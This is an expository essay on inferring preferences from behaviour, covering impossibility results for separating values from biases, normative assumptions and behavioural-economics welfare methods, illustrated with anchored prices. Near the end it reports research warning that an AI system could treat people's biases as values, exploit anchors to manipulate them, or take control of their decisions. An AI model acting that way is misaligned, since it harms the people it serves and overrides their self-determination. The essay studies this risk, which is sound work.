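When every reward function is possible, no compromise is safe. The proof comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied artificial agents that see a distorted version of their true reward. Take any reward function R with values between 0 and 1, and pair it with its reverse, 1 − R. Over t steps the totals under R and its reverse always add up to t, so whatever the agent gains under one it loses under the other. Let D be the difference under R between the best and the worst policy. For any policy at all,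 the regret under R and the regret under the reverse add up to D, and at least one of them must be D/2 or more. Choosing the R with the largest D gives

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R),

where Reg(π, R) is the reward that policy π loses under R compared with the best policy.

Suppose the assistant is choosing Maya's dinner, and she values either the café at 1 and the donut at 0, or the reverse. Tossing a coin loses half a point on average in either case, while always choosing the same option loses a full point if she prefers the other.

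Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same bound to inferred preferences, because an unknown planner hides the true reward just as an unknown distortion does. Without assumptions about the planner, acting on any reward function that fits the behaviour could lead to at least half of the greatest possible regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a later version of the bound, which measures regret as a share of the attainable value. In this version, every policy loses at least half of that value under some possible reward function, provided that the set of possible reward functions includes enough rewards together with their inverses.

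The bound describes the worst case. An observer who thinks it very unlikely that Maya wants to lose money will expect far less regret, but that judgement does not come from her behaviour.

### A preference for simple explanations

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule, Occam's razor, helps overcome many impossibility results in machine learning. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that it is not enough to separate an agent's values from its biases using behaviour alone.

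They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A prior based on this measure halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take the simplest decomposition of the policy, whatever it may be.
2. Apply its planner to its reward function, which yields the policy.
3. Turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. To get the greedy pair, for example, add an instruction that returns 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and an instruction that picks the action with the highest reward.

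The instructions in the last two steps are short, however complicated the person is. If they take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest decomposition. Reversing the signs of a planner and a reward function also takes only a short instruction, so (−p, −R) is within c bits of (p, R).

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the correct description of Maya is a single character and all the others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the instructions above are short. The condition seems fair, because ordinary programming languages meet it, and if a language contained the right answer in advance, its designer would have put it there.

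In science, the choice of language usually matters less as data accumulate, because wrong theories eventually make wrong predictions. Rival decompositions of one policy all predict the same behaviour, so observing the person never changes their relative probabilities from those in the prior. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares them with general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. A physicist who chose the angel theory would still predict everything correctly, but a machine that chooses the wrong preferences will pursue the wrong outcomes. One reader of the post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. The machine is meant to learn that the coffee is a habit the person would rather lose, but it could equally conclude that avoiding heroin is the mistake.

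The size of c determines how strongly Occam's razor can favour one explanation over another. If c is 20 bits, two explanations "of comparable complexity" can still differ in prior probability by a factor of about a million. That difference could easily favour the wrong explanation, even though it would look like strong evidence. Whether Maya or her sign-reversed double has the shorter program may depend only on notation, because "max" and "min" are equally long and a programmer can list the same quantities as benefits or as costs.

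### Whether the right decomposition is complex

The results so far are proved for any reasonable language. They show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that these pairs are simpler than the decomposition people would endorse. If the endorsed decomposition were the simplest, the razor would rank it first, perhaps by a small margin. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much more complex than the simplest pair.

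"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" uses anchoring as its main example. It argues that the planner has to specify how strong anchoring is for each good and each person, not just that it exists. For the social security experiment, the planner would have to account for why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and why the percentages and correlations came out as they did. A reasonable decomposition needs this detail because it implies a definite amount of regret in every situation the person might face. The degenerate pairs need almost none of it, because the indifferent and greedy pairs have zero regret everywhere and the anti-greedy pair loses the same amount at every step.

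The chocolate example is weaker than it looks. The chocolates' prices correlated more strongly with the students' digits than the wine prices did, but the anchor moved the wine prices further. The sample is so small that the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance, and a planner does not need to reproduce chance differences. The broader point still holds, because susceptibility to anchoring probably does vary between people and between goods.

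They also argue that judgements about bias vary too much to follow from behaviour alone. In a 1984 study by Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same actions differently. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. How an observer divides behaviour into values and biases therefore depends on the observer as well as the person observed. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for separating values from errors without finding one.

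Even so, the degenerate pairs may not be simpler than a decomposition into values and biases. Each contains the person's whole policy, which is extremely complicated, and the shortest program for that policy might work out the person's values and biases along the way. For instance, a program could compute Maya's price for each of a thousand books after any anchor by storing her value for each book and a single w. The greedy pair would then consist of the anchored decomposition plus some extra instructions, so it would be longer.

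*Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates the case by claiming that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour. A reader doubted this because behaviour contains a great deal of information. The reply was that "people are always fully rational" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any account with biases. But this assumes that the rational account is simpler, which is what the reply needs to show. Nora's reward function needs a term for the anchor just as Maya's planner does, so calling the behaviour rational does not by itself make the program shorter.

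The conjecture is probably still true. Maya's prices come from a toy formula that contains a value and an error, but evolution did not divide the brain into a list of values and a list of mistakes. The shortest description of a person's behaviour is therefore unlikely to contain either list. If so, separating values from mistakes requires additional information about where to draw the line between them.

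Two of the three NeurIPS 2018 reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper had serious objections. One complained that the draft made strong claims about people without any experiment involving them. This objection applies to the conjecture but not to the theorems, which need no experiment because they hold for any policy. The other reviewer said that the regret bound was already in Everitt and colleagues' paper, that the draft assumed the complexity of human bias without justifying it, and that the results meant little if the constant was large. After reading the authors' response, this reviewer found the complexity assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little new in the regret bound, which the published paper credits to Everitt and colleagues.

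### Other ways of measuring simplicity

A measure of simplicity that also penalises slow programs might exclude the degenerate pairs. If Maya can state any whole number of pence from £0 to £10, the greedy planner has to check 1,001 prices, running her entire policy each time to see whether the price matches. This pair's complexity would rise by about 10 bits if we added the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, and by far more if we added the running time itself.

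Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy, so it incurs no penalty. The greedy pair can also avoid the penalty if the planner receives the reward function's program rather than only its outputs. The planner can then detect that the program is a wrapper around a policy and run that policy once.

Limiting the complexity of just the planner or just the reward function doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair keeps one of the two as simple as possible. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow hybrids, such as one in which Maya cares about nothing on even dates and, on odd dates, is rewarded for whatever she does. Nobody has proved that such hybrids are simpler than a reasonable decomposition, but Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect them to be more complex. They also say that most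 of the balancing rules they have heard seem designed only to avoid their theorem.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes a better-motivated rule of favouring simple reward functions while assuming that people are good at optimising them. This counts against the greedy pair, whose reward function is as complicated as the whole policy, and against the sign-reversed Maya, who wants to lose money but is very bad at it. It does not clearly separate Maya from Nora, because Maya has the simpler reward function but makes a 29p mistake, while Nora has one more term in hers and makes no mistake. The choice between them depends on how much error the rule accepts in exchange for a simpler reward function, and no amount of behavioural data can determine that.

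### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without any theorems. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The *easy goal inference problem* is to use that table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. It is "easy" because data and computation are unlimited, but Christiano still considered it wide open.

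Christiano argues that accuracy is the wrong standard. Machine learning improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of Maya would state £4.40 after a £10 anchor, just as she does. To do better than Maya, a machine needs a model of her errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. The error model therefore also determines which parts of her behaviour count as her values.

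Behaviour alone doesn't show which row of the table, if any, gives Maya's real valuation. Even the row for her price when she has seen no number is only one more piece of behaviour. Treating that price as correct means assuming that numbers distort her judgement and never inform it, which is false if the £10 came from a knowledgeable bookseller.

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks where people are close to rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Describing how people depart from rational pursuit of their goals may be as hard as describing everything they do, and he suspects that researchers with a mature cognitive science would find that the question of how people depart from rationality was not well defined. His claim that the problem is open is weaker than a proof that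 it has no solution, but his argument doesn't depend on how simplicity is measured, so the objections about programming languages don't affect it.

### Later work

More recent research mostly accepts the impossibility result and adds information that behaviour alone does not provide. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add known rewards, training a model on examples of behaviour paired with their rewards so that it learns to infer the reward directly from behaviour. They prove that with enough examples the method makes the best possible inference, even if people behave in strange ways, provided that they behave in the same ways later.

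An agent's beliefs can also be recovered from its choices when its goal is known. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems, describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt on how to do this. Suppose a doctor wants to cure patients, and treatment A can work only if a hidden condition is present, while treatment B can work only if it is absent. The observer varies the probability of the condition and notes when the doctor switches from B to A. A doctor who switches at 60% instead of 50% must believe that A works two-thirds as often when the condition is present as B does when it is absent. An observer who didn't know the doctor's goal couldn't draw that conclusion, because the doctor might dislike A's side effects. Levine writes that goals and beliefs cannot both be recovered from behaviour without further assumptions.

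Inferring values is also harder when people's behaviour changes as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume either that a learner's average regret shrinks towards zero or that the learner's behaviour converges to that of an optimal Boltzmann planner. Under each assumption, they prove either guarantees for particular inference methods or that no such guarantee is possible. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) asks when an observer can identify a user's hidden bias.

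A person may also have no preference to find. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that when two options are too different to compare, a person still has to pick one, and choice data can't distinguish that pick from a real preference. The same applies to Maya if she had no valuation of the paperback before she heard a number.

Mistaking a bias for a value matters more once a machine acts on the mistake. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that a system could classify people's irrationalities as values and then optimise for them. A shopping assistant that mistook Maya for Nora would keep paying too much for her books. They add that learning the biases correctly is also risky, because a system that knows how anchors change what people will pay can use them to exploit people.

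### How people infer one another's preferences

Behaviour alone cannot separate values from bias, even though people regularly work out what others want and often agree. For example, nearly everyone would say that a shopper who pays more for wine after writing down a high social security number has made a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people reach the same conclusions about someone's values, they must share assumptions that neither the behaviour nor a preference for simplicity supplies. These assumptions feel like plain observation, just as recognising a face feels effortless although programming a computer to do it took decades. Agreement shows that human observers start from similar assumptions, but not that those assumptions are right. Observers may share them because they have similar minds and can ask themselves what they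 would want in the other person's place.

People conclude that Maya has a bias, and is not like Nora, because they share the assumption that hardly anyone cares how close their price is to a random number. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a belief a *normative assumption*, and they hope that a few simple ones, combined with enough data, would let an observer infer the rest.

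## Assumptions that count an anchor as a bias and a taste as a preference

An observer needs a normative assumption to treat Maya differently from Nora. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong looks for one by comparing three things that could change what someone pays for chocolates: an irrelevant number, such as the last two digits of their social security number; whether the seller is ordinarily polite or very rude; and whether the chocolates taste delicious or disgusting.

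In each case, the price changes when one detail changes, so the prices alone do not distinguish the cases. Armstrong expects nearly everyone to call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the taste a preference. He expects more disagreement about the rude seller, because rudeness does not change the chocolates but many people think it is reasonable to take it into account. He did not run a survey, but his predictions about the number and the taste are hard to doubt.

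Armstrong proposes basing normative assumptions on people's internal models of one another. On this approach, two people who would act identically in every situation can still have different values, because their minds produce those actions differently.

### A modeller and an assessor

In 2019, Armstrong turned this idea into a small formal model. An agent, H, watches a film scene and then says how much they would spend on a bar of chocolate. In one version, a character wonders what to pay for the bar and spins a wheel that lands on £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character eats the bar, and H learns whether it contains nuts. H would spend £1 after seeing the low number or the plain bar, and £3 after seeing the high number or the bar with nuts.

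H has two parts. The *modeller*, M, picks out the important facts and gives the final answer, while the *assessor*, A, supplies a price. Both parts receive everything H sees and hears, so the film can affect A even if M leaves it out. The process has four steps:

1. The input reaches M and A. It consists of the film, m, and the question, q: "how much is a bar of chocolate worth?"
2. M sends A a message containing the question and any other facts that M treats as important.
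3. A returns a price, which can depend on both the message and the film.
4. M gives that price as H's answer.

After the wheel scene, M sends only q, but A has also received the film and returns £1 or £3 depending on where the wheel stopped. After the eating scene, M sends q and a variable n, which is 1 if the bar contains nuts and 0 otherwise. A returns £3 if n = 1 and £1 if n = 0.

Armstrong then adds a normative assumption, α, that key variables M does not pass on are irrelevant to the agent's reward function. Under α, the effect of the wheel is a bias, because the number changed the price without appearing in M's message. The effect of the nuts is probably a preference, but not certainly, because α does not guarantee that the agent values everything M includes.

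A second agent, H′, gives exactly the same prices, but its modeller passes on the wheel's number and leaves out the nuts.

| Agent | What changes in the film | M's message to A | Prices | Verdict under α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | The wheel's number | Question only | £1 or £3 | Bias |
| H | Nuts | Question and nuts | £1 or £3 | Probably a preference |
| H′ | The wheel's number | Question and number | £1 or £3 | Probably a preference |
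| H′ | Nuts | Question only | £1 or £3 | Bias |

Armstrong agrees with the verdicts on H′, but he would not call such an agent human. The same assumption, α, could distinguish Maya from Nora, even though they always state the same price. If Maya's modeller sends a query about only the book, while Nora's also includes the last number she heard, the anchor counts as a bias in Maya and probably as a preference in Nora.

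Looking inside the agent gives the observer new facts, but those facts do not imply α. Someone who believed that people's real desires are the ones they keep out of conscious deliberation could assume the opposite, that only the variables M leaves out matter to the agent. That assumption would reverse every classification in the table, even though the agent's internal structure is the same.

### What the variables stand for

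Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point with their poker player, Alice, whose call is consistent with wanting either to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. They write a short program for each motive:

- The money program estimates the probability that Alice will win from her cards and the shared cards on the table. It calls if this probability is above 0.5.
- The love program estimates the probability that she will win from Bob's behaviour. It calls if this probability is below 0.5.

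Alice's hand loses to only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, so the money program puts her chance of winning at 99.9% and calls. If Bob's confidence suggests she has only a 20% chance of winning, the love program also calls. Alice calls in both cases, but an observer who can read the program knows what she wants.

Reading the program helps only if the variables mean what their names suggest. If somebody swapped the labels for Alice's cards and Bob's behaviour, a reader who trusted the labels would misunderstand what Alice was responding to. A brain has no labels, so the observer has to work out what each signal stands for, which philosophers call the *symbol grounding* problem. The chocolate model has this problem too. H's message about the nuts and H′'s message about the wheel both consist of the question and a single 0 or 1. An observer who mistook one message for the other,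 or the assessor for the modeller, would get the verdict wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that, in practice, we could learn Alice's motive by watching her in other situations, such as one where she knows Bob's hand. But this also requires normative assumptions, for instance that she wants the same thing from one hand to the next.

### Hard cases

Armstrong's assumption works well for the chocolates because he chose which variables the modeller passes on. It gives less convincing results for tastes that people do not know they have. Suppose Maya keeps returning to a quiet café but has never noticed that noise bothers her. Her modeller does not pass on the noise level, so under α, her attraction to the café counts as a bias. If a friend pointed out the noise level, she would probably say she likes quiet places.

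Habits cause a similar problem. Someone who buys the same chocolate bar every afternoon without thinking may send no message to the assessor. Read literally, α then implies that no feature of the bar is relevant to them, not even the taste that first made them choose it.

A variable can also be in the message even if the person doesn't value it. If Maya believes that a random £10 is an expert's valuation, her modeller will pass it on, but she cares about the number only as evidence. She might also deliberately offer less to a seller with a foreign accent and later be ashamed of it, yet α would not exclude the accent from her reward function.

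Even where α correctly treats an influence as irrelevant, it does not determine what the person would have wanted without it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than after lunch. Their hunger when they chose was a poor reason for wanting a different snack a week later, but we cannot infer from this whether they should have had the apple or the Mars bar. Similarly, α makes the wheel irrelevant to H but leaves open whether the chocolate is worth £1, £3 or something in between.

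The rude seller is a difficult case because the same lower price could have different causes. If buying from him leaves Maya feeling humiliated, that feeling is part of what she gets for her money. But if his rudeness only makes her expect worse chocolates, she is mistaken about them. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) study cases like the first, in which choosing affects people's welfare through emotions such as guilt, pride and anxiety. Using a laboratory experiment and surveys, they find that standard methods for inferring welfare from choices give wrong answers in such cases, and that people's reported happiness and satisfaction also don't capture everything that matters.

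An observer could ask the person whether her choice reflected a bias or a preference. Ferreira's *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* separates inconsistent choices that people endorse from those they judge to be mistakes. In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira gives the example of Norah, who has chosen between an apple and a Snickers bar in two situations. A week later, she says she would want herself to choose the Snickers in both, and Ferreira treats this as evidence that the Snickers is better for her by her own standards.

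Reflection works better than α for the noisy café and the foreign accent, because Maya can endorse an influence she had not noticed and reject one she had noticed. But her answer is also behaviour, and biases can affect it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with details as trivial as question order, and that people have blind spots about their own biases.

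### Rankings that hold under every anchor

Economists face the same problem when they assess how a policy affects people who choose inconsistently. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, divide each decision into the available options and an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may change what the person chooses but that a planner does not treat as relevant to the person's welfare. One of their examples is exposure to an anchor.

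Inferring preferences from choices requires some limit on what counts as part of an option. If every detail counted, a book bought after seeing £10 and the same book bought after seeing £0 would be different goods. Each good would then be available in only one decision, so past choices would offer little guidance.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking which features would stay the same if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A chocolate bar contains nuts whoever chooses it, so an assistant buying one for Maya can ask whether she likes nuts. The number Maya has just seen is a fact about her as the chooser, so it is an ancillary condition. The rude seller is harder to classify, because Maya need not meet him if her assistant does the shopping, but she may still object to giving him her money. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will disagree about which features are ancillary conditions,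 so their method still relies on a normative assumption.

Once they have drawn the line, they rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. Suppose the paperback is worth £2 to Maya, her anchoring weight is 0.3, and she may have seen any anchor from £0 to £10. The most she would pay then lies between £1.40 and £4.40. She would always pay £1 and never pay £5, but whether she would pay £3 depends on the anchor. Her assistant should therefore buy the book for less than £1.40 and refuse to pay more than £4.40, but it has no guidance at prices in between.

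This ranking has no cycles, and it never overrules a choice, so if Maya picks an option under some anchor, no available alternative ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other ranking that never overrules a choice makes fewer distinctions. If a person is consistent under each fixed anchor, as in coherent arbitrariness, their criterion amounts to imagining a separate version of the person for each anchor and ranking one option above another exactly when every version prefers it.

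The range depends heavily on which anchors the observer considers. Its width is the anchoring weight times the difference between the highest and lowest anchors, so adding a £100 anchor would raise the top of Maya's range to £31.40. The range includes her underlying value only if that value lies between the lowest and highest anchors. With anchors from £5 to £10, the range is £2.90 to £4.40, and every price in it is above her underlying value.

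Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices made under suspect conditions, with good justification. Without the anchors above £4, for example, Maya's range would shrink to £1.40–£2.60. But her choices do not show which anchors to discard.

### Explicit models of mistakes

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, make stronger assumptions to recover preferences more precisely. They start with choices where the person's goal is obvious, use those to detect a mistaken belief, and then allow for that belief when interpreting choices where the goal is less obvious.

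Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row. A woman can bet on heads, which pays $1 with probability 0.55 if heads comes up, or on tails, which pays $1 with probability 0.45 if tails comes up. She bets on tails. If she wants the best chance of winning, she must believe that tails is now more likely than heads, which is the gambler's fallacy.

After another six heads, she chooses to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she chooses the reverse. Both times she chose to get blueberries on the result she thinks is "due", so we can infer that she prefers them. We could instead suppose that she enjoys betting against streaks, but then we would learn nothing about which berries she likes.

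Anchored prices are harder to treat this way because there is no objective probability to check a valuation against. The observer has to assume that the anchor does not change how much Maya likes the book. With that assumption and the linear model, her prices of £1.40 after £0 and £4.40 after £10 imply a weight of 0.3 on the anchor and a value of £2 for the book. These estimates are much more precise than Bernheim and Rangel's range, but Nora's prices would give the same estimates, which would be wrong for her.

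Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* answers such worries by arguing that economists cannot avoid assumptions of this kind even when people are fully rational. For example, a person might pick cake over a painful death whenever both are available, but be happiest if death were imposed with no alternative. We reject this description using common sense, because no choice could refute it. Offering a choice removes the condition that supposedly makes death attractive.

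Common sense is less helpful when several mistakes could explain the same behaviour. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic, and would commit to that in advance, but asks for it during labour. She may have failed to imagine the pain beforehand, which would make her later choice better for her, or she may have a problem with self-control, which would make her earlier plan better. Her change of mind reveals a mistake but does not show which decision was mistaken. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that the two explanations predict differently.

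### People whose choices do not change

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) infer what they can about preferences from people whose choices the framing does not affect. Suppose 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out to prevent it. Each customer sees only one of these policies, so we cannot directly observe which customers would choose the same way under both.

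Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- A customer's preference does not depend on the policy.
- Which policy a customer sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as when the company assigns policies at random.
- Customers who would choose the same way under both policies choose what they prefer.
- The default pushes everyone it affects towards accepting it.

Under these assumptions, the 40% of customers who opt in would share their data under either policy, and the 35% who opt out would refuse under either. Of these consistent customers, who make up 75% of the total, 53% (40/75) prefer to share. The other 25% follow the default and reveal nothing about their preferences, so the share of all customers who prefer to share could be anywhere from 40% to 65%.

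The same method applies to anchors. Suppose people's values for the paperback are spread evenly from £0 to £10, everyone has an anchoring weight of 0.3, and the book costs £4. After a £0 anchor, only people who value it above £5.71 will buy it, which is 43% of them. After a £10 anchor, everyone who values it above £1.43 will buy it, which is 86%. The consistent people are the 43% who always buy and the 14% who never do. Three-quarters of this consistent group value the book at more than £4, compared with 60% of the whole population.

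The consistent people are unrepresentative because an anchor most easily changes the decisions of those whose values are close to the price. Maya is among the people it changes, so the method doesn't measure her preferences. Goldin and Reck discuss ways to extend the results to everyone, such as comparing people with similar characteristics, but these need further assumptions about how preferences relate to susceptibility. In their data on workplace pensions, employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol.

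People can also choose consistently and still be wrong. If the book costs £2.50 and the only anchors are £5 and £10, Maya will buy it after either one. Under the method, she would count as preferring the book to £2.50, although it is worth only £2 to her. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their approach can't detect a mistake that people make under every condition the researcher observes.

### Whether there is a value to recover

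All of this assumes that a correct answer exists, even if it is only a range. Infante and colleagues doubt this. They call attempts to work out what people would choose without errors of reasoning *preference purification*, and argue that these attempts rely on a model of a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no basis in psychology for believing that this inner agent exists.

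One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who owned a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, whereas students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low, although owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much.

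Better reasoning might not settle which option a person prefers. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is. If these facts do not determine which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. In that case, Joe's sensitivity to the display is not a mistake, and he has no hidden preference to discover.

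The literature on constructed preferences similarly holds that people often work out a price only when somebody asks for one, using whatever is on their mind, including an anchor. If so, Maya's £2 would be the result of one way of asking her, and there would be no more reason to treat it as her real value than £4.40.

The philosopher Hausman, whose account of welfare Infante and colleagues criticise, replied by questioning their claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. Beck (2023) argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above* that purification does not need an inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On this view, a purified preference can be part of a coherent set of attitudes without coming from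 flawless reasoning hidden inside the person.

Beck's reply makes purification more plausible but does not guarantee a single answer. A student could make their valuations of the mug coherent by settling on $3.12, $7.12 or $5, as long as they used the same figure whether or not they owned the mug.

Even without one exact value, some prices would be better than others. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, as when confusing tariffs lead people to pay more than they need to for identical electricity. Suppose careful thought would tell Maya only that the paperback is worth between £1 and £3 to her. An anchor that moved her price from £1.50 to £2.50 would not have caused a mistake, but a price of £4.40 would still be one. An observer who reported her value as exactly £2 would be claiming more precision than her preferences have.

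This objection applies less to Bernheim and Rangel's approach, because they define welfare by people's choices without assuming hidden objectives behind them. Their range of £1.40 to £4.40 makes sense even if Maya has no underlying value. However, Infante and colleagues find the basic criterion rather unhelpful and regard discarding suspect choices as similar to purification.

### Paternalism

Calling a choice a mistake can also make it easier to justify interfering with it. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options, as ways to make people better off by their own standards. Infante and colleagues point out how much this defence depends on the idea of mistakes. A parent who limits a small child's chocolate overrules something the child really wants, but a policymaker who can describe an adult's choice as an error appears to be helping by overruling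 it.

Kőszegi and Rabin answer that their method respects people's values because it infers those values from people's own behaviour. In most of their examples, it does not rule out any option in advance. They also consider it paternalistic to refuse to study mistakes for fear of what governments might do with the results. They admit that their assumptions may contain value judgements, but say that the assumptions of standard economics may too.

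The worry is more serious when a machine does the inferring. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their own policy scores badly on that function. A manipulative advertisement is a mild example. But they also show that a machine that maximises an imperfectly rational person's reward has an incentive to take control of their decisions. An assistant could save Maya the 29p that her anchored price costs her by naming the price for her. Nothing in her reward function, as modelled here, penalises this, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination.

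The assistant could instead tell Maya that the £10 was random and let her name the price. Hausman and Welch argue that rational persuasion of this kind respects people's control over their decisions, whereas exploiting flaws in their decision-making does not. If Maya still names £4.40, the assistant has to decide whether to follow her informed choice or its model of her bias.

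## Data and experiments that can identify a bias

Suppose an observer accepts the normative assumption that Maya's values do not depend on an irrelevant number. This rules out Nora, so the prices people state after different anchors become evidence about their planner. An experimenter who controls the anchors can then measure how much they shift the stated prices, but needs further assumptions to infer what the good is worth without an anchor.

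### Random anchors

Under the linear model, if everyone has the same v and w, the average price plotted against the anchor is a straight line with slope w and intercept (1 − w)v. The experimenter has to assign the anchors at random, so that people who see high numbers are otherwise like people who see low ones. In a real market, keen readers may seek out expensive bookshops, and the slope would then reflect both their love of books and anchoring.

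When people differ, the slope estimates their average weight, but the intercept is the average of (1 − w)v, which depends on how people's weights relate to their values. Suppose half of them value a book at £2 and have a weight of 0.1, while the other half value it at £6 and have a weight of 0.5. The slope is 0.3 and the intercept is £2.40. Dividing £2.40 by 0.7 gives an average value of £3.43, but the true average is £4.

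The value also depends on the shape of the curve. Armstrong's toy agent, H, would pay £1 for a chocolate bar after seeing £0.01 and £3 after seeing £100. The linear and logarithmic models both fit these two prices exactly:

| | Linear model | Logarithmic model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring weight, w | 0.020 | 0.119 |
| Underlying value, v | £1.02 | £1.87 |
| Predicted price after £10 | £1.20 | £2.28 |

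The value of the chocolate is 83% higher under the logarithmic model. A third anchor, such as £10, would show which curve fits H better, but it would not measure v directly.

In both models, a person repeats the anchor only when it equals v, so an experimenter could find v by varying the anchor until the person repeats it. This works only if an anchor equal to a person's value doesn't change their answer, which is another assumption about the planner. Someone who habitually bids 20% below their value would repeat an anchor at 80% of it. And if people stop adjusting at the edge of a plausible range, Maya repeats every anchor between £1 and £3.

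### A group with no anchor

An experimenter can also ask some people for a price without showing them a number, and take their average as v. In the first sound experiment, this control group asked for 43.9 cents on average. The 50-cent anchor therefore raised prices by 15.7 cents, while the 10-cent anchor lowered them by only 4.1 cents. The experimenter could not have learned this from the two anchored groups alone.

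Fitting the linear model to the two anchored averages gives w = 0.495 and v = 69 cents, and the logarithmic model gives v = 63 cents. Both values of v are well above the control group's 43.9 cents. Sampling error may explain part of the gap, or both models may be wrong.

Alternatively, people in the control group may have had their own anchors. If they started from numbers averaging about 18 cents, the linear model fits all three groups perfectly with v = 69 cents. People do seem to start from their own earlier answers in some tasks, and anyone pricing an unfamiliar sound needs some starting point. The control group is therefore a useful benchmark for what people say when the experimenter supplies no number, but what they say equals v only if they have no anchors of their own.

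### Rewards that produce the same choices

Stating a price is a single decision. When decisions have later consequences, the reward function remains ambiguous even if the observer knows the planner exactly.

At the street corner, Maya has a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 and walks on to the café on 95% of days. The logarithm of the odds is

log [P(walk) / P(donut)] = Q(walk) − Q(donut) = 3.

As Rawat and Rust explain, an observer can learn only differences like this one from a policy. Here the observer learns that the Q-value of walking on is 3 higher than that of the donut, but not why. The meal may have a reward of 10 and the walk 0, as before, or Maya may love the street, so that the walk has a reward of 9 and the meal 0. The Q-value of walking on is 9 in both cases.

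Moving reward between steps like this is an example of *potential shaping*. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, and replace the reward with

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s).

This lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the choice probabilities do not change. In the example, Φ is 10 at the café and 0 everywhere else.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a version of the Boltzmann planner that adds a bonus for varied choices. They prove that for each assignment of values to the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function contains nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, which leaves one number per state undetermined. Skalse and Abate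 (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to optimal and ordinary Boltzmann planners, and to rewards that also depend on where an action leads.

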